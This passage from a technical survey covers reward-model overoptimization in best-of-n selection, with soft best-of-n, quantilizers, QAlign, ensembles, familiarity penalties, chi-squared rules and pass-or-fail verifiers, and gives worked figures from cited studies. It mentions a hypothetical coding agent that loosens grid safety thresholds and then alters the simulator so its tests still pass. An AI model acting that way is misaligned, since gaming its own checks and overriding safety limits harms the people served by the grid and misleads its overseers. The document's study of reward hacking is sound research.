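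This kind of dependence can arise if a reward model learns a rule from ordinary answers and applies it too widely. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model could reasonably learn to score longer answers higher, and nothing in the data would show when an answer is too long. They had seen a related problem in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

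Best-of-n can draw answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, even if that data came from the same base model. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 training comparisons, which contained at most 180,000 answers. A kind of answer that appears once in a million draws would most likely be missing from that set, but best-of-60,000 would draw it in about 6% of runs. If the reward model overrated it, best-of-n would return it.

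The input-format experiment by Gui and colleagues comes close to directly testing the effect of unfamiliar inputs. With Tulu-3 and the usual format, the top-scoring 1% of answers to a set of mathematics problems were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. In the unfamiliar answer-only format, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. Both formats used the same answers, so the decline came entirely from how the reward model handled its input.

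### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the curve of true reward has a simple shape whatever the error. They assume that no two answers tie, that the true reward has upper and lower limits, and that a larger n steadily shifts probability toward higher percentiles, as best-of-n does. Their theorem then states that the average true reward follows one of four regimes as n grows: it rises, falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

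| Regime | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Keeps falling |

The paper calls this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but reward hacking is only one of the four regimes. A perfect reward model satisfies every assumption and produces steady improvement. At most, the theorem would show that if the true reward rises and then falls, it doesn't rise again.

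Even this is too strong for an arbitrary true reward. The proof uses a mathematical result about a fixed function, but the function in question changes with n. A counterexample is easy to build. Suppose every answer in the bottom half of the proxy ranking is wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are right, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are wrong, and the top 0.01% are right. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

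0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The curve starts at 49%, rises to 93% at n = 6, falls to about 5% near n = 450, and then climbs toward 100%.

Gui and colleagues prove a version without this flaw, in which the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than R. If R rises to a single peak and then falls, the average true reward can't have more than one peak, so a developer can safely stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps. Nobody knows in advance whether a real reward model has an R of this shape, although it is a natural first guess.

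### A limit on harm, but no promise of improvement

The n-fold cap holds whether the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, related to length, or produced by a manipulative model. In the misfire example, best-of-100 returns a misfire 9.5% of the time, just under the 10% cap.

The cap does not guarantee any gain in true reward. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-100, but in the length example it lowers true reward by 0.43, nearly twice as much as best-of-100 does, because it samples evenly from the longest 1% of answers. With heavy-tailed error, the tradeoff gets worse as q shrinks because the average true reward returns toward the base average while the guarantee's upper bound on hidden harm grows in proportion to 1/q.

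### Objectives over a vast range of outcomes

The stakes are higher when an agent chooses strategies that affect the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions leading to them. In its example, a coding agent maintains an electrical grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger these shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

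The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and ask how much information about people's preferences an objective needs if an agent that fully optimizes it is to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

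(1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and another that does so with a probability close to the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective. The factor 1/p appears because the best outcome may be out of reach, so the objective must also rank many alternatives correctly.

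With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the arbitrary objective, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, an amount a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals because they assume that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent takes terabytes and that the agent needs millions or billions of alternatives.

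The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Reward models are useful because they generalize, so this is a severe restriction. An extension of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. The researchers argue that 1/p could remain just as large, but they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

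They also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy reward and some strength of optimization under a KL penalty will beat the best that an uninformed agent can do. The only condition is that some of the strategies that look equally promising to an uninformed agent turn out better than others. The theorem does not identify the proxy or the right strength, so it gives no way to choose n. It also assumes that optimization starts from strategies containing no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model's base distribution contains a great deal. The model's answers may therefore include competent ways to cause harm even before any selection.

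## Softer and more cautious selection rules

In best-of-n, a single setting, n, controls both how widely a developer searches and how strongly the reward model's scores determine the choice. A larger n finds better answers, but it also raises the chance of choosing a bad answer that the reward model overrated. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's weakness to using one setting for both. Several newer rules separate the two, some by choosing less greedily among the samples and others by lowering scores that look unreliable.

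### Choosing at random with weights

Soft best-of-n picks one of n samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 every sample has the same chance, and as β grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. The chances for the four invented answers about autumn leaves are as follows.

| Answer | Proxy reward | β = 1 | β = 3 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vague sentence | 0.2 | 13% | 1% | 0% |
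| Advice about raking | −0.8 | 5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Short, clear and correct | 0.9 | 27% | 11% | 0% |
| Long, with a made-up statistic | 1.6 | 55% | 88% | 100% |

With β = 1, the user sees the made-up statistic 55% of the time instead of every time, but now has an 18% chance of getting a vague or irrelevant answer.

Softening also tightens the n-fold cap. If proxy rewards span a range R, the rule picks a sampled answer with probability at most e^(βR)/(e^(βR) + n − 1), so no answer can become more than

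n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR))

times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The logarithm of this expression is the bound on KL divergence in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. With βR = 2, the cap is about 7 at n = 100 and never exceeds e², or 7.4. Extra samples bring the output closer to the tilted distribution instead of making the selection ever stricter. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that this rate is tight.

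Unlike plain best-of-n, the soft rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, which is a drawback when a reward model makes rare, enormous errors. If one answer gets a score of 100 by mistake and the others score below 5, its weight at β = 1 is at least e^95 times that of any other, and the soft rule returns it as reliably as plain best-of-n does. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with its percentile before weighting, so that no two scores differ by more than 1.

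Softening the selection rule also doesn't remove the need to choose n well. In the earlier example, the reward model scores only length, while the true reward peaks at one standard deviation above the average length.

| Rule | Change in true reward from unselected answers |
|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | −0.23 |
| Soft best-of-100, β = 1 | about +0.5 |
| Best-of-5 | +0.76 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.32 | +0.86 |

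If a developer is committed to drawing 100 samples, softening the selection rule turns a loss into a gain. But even at β = 1, which is about the best value in this example, the soft rule does worse than plain best-of-5, which uses a twentieth of the computation. The soft rule shifts the average length by the right amount but leaves the spread as wide as before, so it still returns many answers that are much too short or too long.

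*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a theoretical reason to soften. It bounds the regret, the shortfall in true reward from the best possible answer. For plain best-of-n, the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer. For the soft rule, it depends on an average of squared errors that gives more weight to large ones as β increases. The soft rule's bound also has an extra term, ln(1/p)/β, where p is the base probability of the truly best answers. The bounds therefore favor plain best-of-n when the reward model has no errors, and can favor softening when it is poor. But both are upper bounds, and proving that one rule beats the other would require a lower bound on regret.

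The experiment in the same paper fits this account. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo model answered prompts from a dataset built to expose unsafe behavior, either a strong or a weak reward model was used to select answers, and a language model judged their true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softening reduced the fall.

### A random number of draws

Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, n and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with only one. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with the result. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives the factor for an answer at percentile u:

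(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)).

The factor is largest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws. The cap on any answer is therefore the same as for best-of-n with that many draws.

The shape of Best-of-Poisson's distribution is very close to e^(cu), which gives the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at equal average percentile, its divergence never exceeds the optimum by more than 0.007 nats. This is a small improvement over plain best-of-n, which never exceeds the optimum by more than about 0.023 nats. At an average of 100 draws the two rules are almost identical, with divergences of 3.61 and 3.62 nats. The practical advantage is at the low end, where n must jump from 1 to 2 but μ can take any positive value, because a developer with a poor reward model might want something in between.

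### Finding the turning point

These rules still need someone to choose their strength. HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, does this with a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, writes the average true reward as a function of the setting, and searches for the point where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫ R(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0,

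where R(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. The term 1 + n ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. For n = 100 the dividing line is the 99th percentile. Raising n slightly moves probability from answers below that line to answers above it, and at the best n this exchange neither gains nor loses true reward. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the answers that the rule returns. Once a higher score no longer goes with a better answer in that group, a larger β stops helping.

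The method assumes that true reward has a single turning point, which is not true for every reward model. The slope can also be zero at a minimum, so a careful developer would check the true reward on both sides of that point.

True scores are expensive to obtain, and finding the turning point can take many of them. To locate a turning point near n = 100, a developer must know how true reward behaves in the top few percent of the ranking, and 1,000 scored answers contain only 10 from the top 1%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, using true scores from a language model or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Any errors in those scores then affect the chosen setting.

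They ran two sets of experiments. In the synthetic set, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The researchers made true and proxy rewards agree except at the top of the ranking, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. Even when only the top 5% was reversed, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. At n = 50, plain best-of-n already picks a response from that top 5% in 92% of runs.

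The other experiments used trained reward models, with 12,600 answers to each prompt. AlpacaRM, an established reward model, supplied the gold scores. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with 25% of the labels corrupted. Khalaf and colleagues trained each version four times and scored the answers to 800 prompts. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning n or μ reached the peak, and tuning β reached the same score with a large, fixed n. In some runs the proxy and gold scores conflicted from the start, and the best β was zero, which means the reward model had no effect on selection. The researchers add that developers who have only preference data can find good hyperparameters by ordinary trial and error.

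### Rewriting part of an answer

Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution by reweighting independent samples. This works badly if high-scoring answers are so rare that none are sampled. QAlign, from *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), approaches the same distribution by revising one answer step by step. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution through a long series of small random changes.

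1. Start with an answer from the base model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep everything before that position and have the model write a new ending.
3. Replace the old answer with the new one with probability min{1, e^(β × (new score − old score)) × (old length / new length)}. Otherwise keep the old answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the budget allows.

A new answer of the same length always replaces the old one if it scores higher, and at β = 1 it replaces the old one 37% of the time if it scores one point lower. Over many steps, the answers in the chain follow the tilted distribution. The method needs no access to token probabilities, so it could run on a closed commercial model that can continue a given text. But the steps in a chain must run one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its samples at once.

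Faria and Smith then take a majority vote over the final answers in the chain. For open-ended tasks, they choose the response whose word overlap with the others is highest. They used 128 samples from the GSM8K training set to tune β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals. With a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 samples per question, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model achieved these accuracies.

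| Method | MATH500 (hard mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 53.0% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 49.4% | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 75.4% | 67.1% |

QAlign beats best-of-n by 13.6 points on average, but a plain vote that ignores the reward model also beats best-of-n, by 8.8 points. Most of QAlign's advantage may therefore come from voting. The remaining 4.8 points are better evidence for the sampling method. Majority voting with a preference-trained version of the model averaged 65.6%, slightly below QAlign.

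Faria and Smith show that best-of-n approximately matches the tilted distribution when scores follow a bell curve. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 corresponds to a strength β of about 2.4 and best-of-4,096 to about 3.5. Best-of-n therefore moves toward higher scores as n grows, while QAlign keeps β fixed and uses extra computation to approximate the same target.

The n-fold cap does not hold for QAlign, because later proposals continue text already selected using the reward model's scores. At convergence, the tilted distribution has a cap of e^(βR). This cap can be loose if scores vary widely, and a chain that reaches an answer with a mistakenly huge score will almost never leave it. The final vote can then increase the most common answer's probability by much more than that cap allows.

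### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. The developer can rank answers by the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

The benefit of averaging several reward models depends on how much of their error they share. In the bell-curve example, the true reward and the reward model's error both have variance 1, and best-of-100 raises the true reward by 1.77. If five reward models make independent errors, averaging them cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the gain to 2.29. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the gain is only 1.98, and adding more such models could raise it to at most 2.05.

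When errors are rare but enormous, how the scores are combined matters more than how many models there are. Suppose each of five models wrongly scores one answer in 1,000 above 100. Averaging is worse than using a single model, because one such error is enough to lift the average above every ordinary score, and about one answer in 200 will have one. Taking the lowest score almost eliminates the problem, since all five models would have to make the error on the same answer.

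The reward models in an ensemble may all make the same error if they learned it from the same data, and selection rules based on the ensemble don't correct errors that all its members share. If five reward models all prefer long answers, for example, they will all score padding highly, so a penalty for disagreement won't correct the error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* presents the hopeful side of this approach, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtitled their 2023 study *Helping or Herding?* "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

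### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model tends to be least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tries to detect such answers directly by reversing a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict.

The method, called caution, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base model. The network's squared error is low for familiar kinds of answer and high for unfamiliar ones, so the selection rule penalizes unfamiliar answers by subtracting a multiple of that error from the proxy reward. Training the network requires only prompts and the base model's answers, with no labels for correctness.

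Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The base model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
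| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced the damage from large n. The 15.5% improvement the researchers highlight for GSM8K is relative and compares the new method's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both use n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

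On the two harder test sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This result depends as much on the reward model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, as on the penalty. One of the paper's examples suggests that the penalty may be detecting failures to follow instructions. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model ranked first a wordy, incorrect solution that lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th place to first. Familiarity is a good guide when ordinary answers follow the instructions and exploits do not, but it can mislead when an excellent answer looks strange or a harmful one looks ordinary.

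The small network also has to be somewhat bad at reproducing the reward model's representations. Larger versions reproduced them about twice as accurately but made selection slightly less accurate, because they had also become good at reproducing the representations of strange answers. Predicting the output of a randomly initialized network, as the original technique does, did not improve peak accuracy at any penalty strength.

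### Limiting the average likelihood ratio

Huang and colleagues leave the scores alone and restrict how far the output may move from the base distribution. Their starting point is an inequality for any selection rule. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, its average error on selected answers is at most

√C × ε,

where C is the likelihood ratio of a selected answer, averaged over selected answers. For best-of-100, C is about 50, so the error can grow about sevenfold. To keep C small, their method maximizes expected proxy reward minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which rises in step with C. The best distribution under this penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by

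max{0, (r − t)/s},

where r is the proxy reward, s is the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and s is 0.02, then t is 0.8. An answer with a score below 0.8 never appears, one at 0.9 becomes 5 times as likely and one at 1.0 becomes 10 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same cap would give the full factor of 10 to everything above 0.9.

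The algorithm uses one batch of samples to estimate t. It then goes through a new batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one it accepts. The largest factor is at most R/s + 1, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/s. For the tilted distribution, the same procedure can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the strength of the tilt.

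Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to unselected answers, while their method raised it by 0.9%. Their method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 pairings of task and reward model, but many differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favors their method, since they tuned s but kept n at a very large value. Yu and colleagues note that the method rarely beats best-of-n with a well-tuned n, and they consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike.

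### Whether best-of-n is optimal

The theoretical case for the chi-squared rule is stronger than the experimental one. Huang and colleagues measure success by expected true reward and compare each rule with a better distribution that the developer would like to match. For best-of-n, the upper bound on the shortfall has two parts, one proportional to 1/n and one that grows with √n × ε, where ε is the reward model's error. Choosing n to balance them gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and they prove that in some cases no choice of n does better. The chi-squared rule achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, which no algorithm can improve on in general. If ε is 0.001, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n with about 100 draws and 0.001 for the chi-squared rule with about 1,000.

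The gap mostly disappears if the target distribution never raises any answer's probability by more than a modest factor, because best-of-n with the right n is then nearly optimal for expected reward too. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers meet this condition when correct answers are reasonably common, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their experiments showed so little difference.

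Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable verdict by changing the measure of success to the win rate. Developers train reward models on comparisons, they argue, so it is unclear whether a numerical true reward even exists. Squared error has another flaw: doubling every score changes the error but not the answer that best-of-n selects. They define the reward model's error instead as the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it ranks differently from the true reward, with half weight for ties. If this share is ε, the shortfall in win rate for best-of-n is at most of the order of

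n × ε × ln(1/ε) + (the excess).

The excess is the part of the target distribution's probability above about n/ln(1/ε) times the base probability. Drawing n samples cannot reliably reproduce this part. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every algorithm, and best-of-n with a tuned n matches it up to the logarithm. Gui and colleagues proved their earlier near-optimality result by assuming that the reward model identified wins correctly.

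The two papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, have compatible results but use different measures of loss. In the sales example, an email with a false medical claim and a slightly dull email both lose to an ordinary one. The win rate treats these failures as equal, even though the false claim costs $100,000. Sriraman and Block show that a small ranking error guarantees nothing about expected reward. They call the earlier finding of suboptimality "an artifact of the assumptions", which is fair for chatbots competing in preference tests, but expected reward is the more relevant measure for rare and serious harms.

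### A quantilizer from statistical premises

Even with tuning, n can be set too high, so Sriraman and Block look for a rule that remains safe as the number of samples grows. They maximize expected proxy reward minus a penalty on any probability an answer receives above M times its base value. The penalty per unit of excess probability equals R, the largest possible difference between two scores. Moving a unit of probability to a better answer can never gain more than R, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The problem therefore reduces to maximizing expected proxy reward under a cap of M, which Taylor had already solved.

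The solution is the base distribution restricted to the top 1/M of answers by proxy reward, which is exactly a q-quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block sample from it approximately by drawing N answers and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. This is again the direct quantilizer sampler, so the cap of M holds for any N. They cite neither Taylor's 2015 paper nor any other work on quantilizers, so they appear to have found the rule independently.

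The central step in their proof is also the same as Taylor's. Let the hidden cost of an answer be the chance that the proxy and true rewards disagree about how it compares with a random ordinary answer. The average cost under the base distribution is ε, and a rule with a cap of M can raise it to at most M × ε. Taylor used this argument for unknown harms, and Sriraman and Block use it for ranking errors. The shortfall in win rate is then at most of the order of

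M × ε + 1/N + (the excess above M times the base probability).

Only the 1/N term depends on the number of samples, and it shrinks as N grows. With ε = 0.001 and M = 50, the error term is 0.05 for any N. For plain best-of-1,000, the corresponding term is about 7, which is uninformative because a win rate cannot exceed 1. If opponents' answers come from another model, the 1/N term becomes √(M/N), and the error term also grows with how far that model differs from the base model.

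Sriraman and Block prove that the bound stops getting worse as N increases, which is weaker than their claim that the rule "provably eliminates reward-hacking". With N no larger than M, the rule is identical to best-of-N and can show the same rise and fall. A badly chosen M can also do damage that drawing more samples does not repair. In the length example, the reward model ranks 92% of pairs correctly, so ε is 0.08. With M = 100, the error term is 8 and the bound is useless. Once N is large, the returned answers are so long that they win fewer than a third of comparisons with unselected answers. The best M for true reward in that example is about 3.

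The paper is purely theoretical and predicts that plain best-of-n will remain dominant wherever developers can tune n. It does prove that the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse on win rate than the paper's own rule.

### The rules side by side

In the table, R is the range of the proxy rewards, and the cap is the largest factor by which a rule can raise the probability of any answer.

| Rule | Cap | Settings to tune | Use of true labels |
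|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | n | To choose n |
| Soft best-of-n | n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR)) | n and β | To choose β, for example with HedgeTune |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ + 1 | μ | To choose μ, for example with HedgeTune |
| QAlign | e^(βR) at convergence, before the vote | β and the number of steps | None in setting β by acceptance rate |
| Ensemble with best-of-n | n | n and the way of combining scores | To train every member and choose n |
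| Caution | n | n and the weight of the penalty | None for the extra network, some to choose the weight |
| Chi-squared rule | at most R/s + 1 | s | To choose s |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M | M | To choose M |

With the chi-squared rule or the choice from the top 1/M, a developer can fix the strength of selection and then draw as many samples as the budget allows. The same is true of soft best-of-n with a fixed β if the scores have a limited range. An ensemble or a penalty for unfamiliar answers changes which answers are selected, but selection can still make an answer up to n times as likely. These methods therefore protect against rare harms only to the extent that they lower the scores of harmful answers.

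The right strength for any of these rules depends on how reliable the reward model is, and checking that requires some answers whose quality is already known. This applies even to QAlign, which seems not to need true labels. An acceptance rate of 50% shows only that the chain is moving, and a developer could reach the same rate with a reward model that prefers wrong answers.

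## Selection by tests, proof checkers and other verifiers

Many mathematics and programming problems have answers that are either right or wrong, and a program can sometimes check them. Such a program, called a verifier, accepts or rejects each answer, so it gives best-of-n a score with only two values. Verifiers include proof checkers, models trained to recognize correct solutions, and unit tests, which run code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. With a perfect verifier, a developer could keep drawing samples until one passed, without any risk of overoptimization. Real verifiers make mistakes, and the harm depends mainly on how often they accept wrong answers.

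### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Best-of-n solves a problem only if at least one sample is right and the selection rule returns a right one. Coverage is the share of problems that meet the first condition. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that n samples include a right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 samples and almost 100% for 1,000.

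In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows with the number of samples. The models they tested are old and weak by current standards, but the increases in coverage were large.

| Task | Model | Coverage with fewer samples | Coverage with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
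| MATH (mathematics problems) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |

With five attempts per bug, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software bugs for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per bug, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison assumes that the developer already has tests that can identify a successful attempt.

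Without such tests, most of the extra coverage went unused. For the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement from any of the three was from 40.5% to 41.4%, while coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points. Voting can't select a right answer that appears in 1% of samples, because a wrong answer is more common. The reward model could have selected it in principle, but only by ranking a few right answers above thousands of wrong ones.

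Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could recognize from the reasoning. They read 105 solutions that reached the correct final answer to GSM8K problems, and over 90% used valid reasoning. The check covered only Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fairly easy problems, so the result may not hold for Pythia-160M, a tiny model that may well have guessed many of its answers.

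### A ceiling that more samples cannot lift

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. Among all samples, a fraction pt are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. If a program returns one of the accepted samples at random, or simply the first, the chance that it is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, 27% of samples are correct and accepted and 3.5% are wrong and accepted, so a returned answer is correct 89% of the time. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, from 30.5% with one sample to 97% with ten, but does not change the accuracy of the returned answer.

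The ceiling drops quickly as problems get harder. Here it is for t = 0.9.

| Chance that a sample is right | f = 5% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% | 100% |

A verifier that works well on ordinary problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where people most want many samples. Rejecting right answers matters much less than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, even a verifier that rejects 99% of right answers has a ceiling of 100%, and the developer only has to draw more samples.

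A better check does raise the ceiling. When a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, which is 18 in the first example. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the ceiling from 89% to 99.3%. But independence is hard to get. A programmer who didn't think to test a function on an empty list may leave that case out of a second set of tests too.

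Returning the first accepted sample is a quantilizer with a fixed cutoff, where q is the overall acceptance rate. In the example, q is 0.305, so the cap is 1/q, or 3.3, for any number of samples. Best-of-n with a graded score gets stricter as n grows, whereas the strictness of a pass-or-fail check depends on how hard the problem is. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the verifier accepts only correct solutions, the cap is a million.

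### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier usually outputs a probability that an answer is right. If a system returns the answer with the highest probability, its accuracy again rises and then falls as it draws more samples. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI found this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K. They trained a version of GPT-3 on worked solutions, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model to predict those labels. Some labels were misleading, because a solution can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning.

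At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the program returned the top one. With 6 billion parameters each, the solver and verifier together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the search had started to find wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly, though they did not test this explanation.

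Taking the top score out of n is like raising the verifier's acceptance threshold as n grows. In the ceiling formula, both t and f shrink as the threshold rises, and accuracy depends on their ratio. If the highest-scoring solutions include a disproportionate number of wrong ones, t/f falls at high thresholds and so does accuracy. A fixed threshold would prevent the decline on any single problem, but it would sometimes return no answer.

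As another remedy, Cobbe and colleagues let the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, accuracy was highest when the top 3 to 5 voted (3–5%), and with 3,200 it was highest when about the top 30 voted (about 1%). Wrong solutions that a verifier ranks highly can have different final answers, so a single one at the top of the ranking is usually outvoted.

### Weak unit tests

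Programmers write unit tests to catch likely mistakes, but a wrong program can still pass all of them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. One program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set.

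The share of accepted programs that were correct is given by the ceiling formula with t = 1, since every program that passed the larger set had also passed the original tests. This share was lower for weaker models and rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy. For several of the weaker models, it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so even unlimited sampling could not have brought them up to that level. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests for those tasks would have removed much of it.

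The share of wrong answers among those the program returned also grew with the number of samples. This is consistent with a ceiling that does not depend on n, because the ceiling applies to each problem separately. In a hypothetical example, a model is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, and the tests accept all right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Samples per task | Tasks with a right answer returned | Tasks with a wrong answer returned | Tasks with nothing returned |
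|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 3% | 52% |
| 100 | 58% | 42% | 0.1% |

On the hard tasks, the program usually returns nothing with one sample. With 100 samples, it almost always returns something, but it is wrong 83% of the time.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses c, returning an accepted answer is better than returning nothing only when the ceiling is above c/(1 + c). At c = 4 the ceiling must exceed 80%. At c = 8 it must exceed 88.9%, so even the verifier with an 88.5% ceiling does slightly more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues applied penalties of this kind to HumanEval. At c = 4, ignoring the compute used, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. For some weak models it was zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model at all.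 At low penalties, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, where errors accumulated slowly. The researchers found no explanation for this difference.

Benchmark scores can hide this problem completely when the same tests select and grade a program, because every accepted program then counts as correct. Brown and colleagues' 56% on SWE-bench Lite was measured this way. They also found that 11.3% of its problems had unreliable tests, which could give different results for the same program, so repeated attempts had more chances to pass by luck. Tests can also reject correct programs. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

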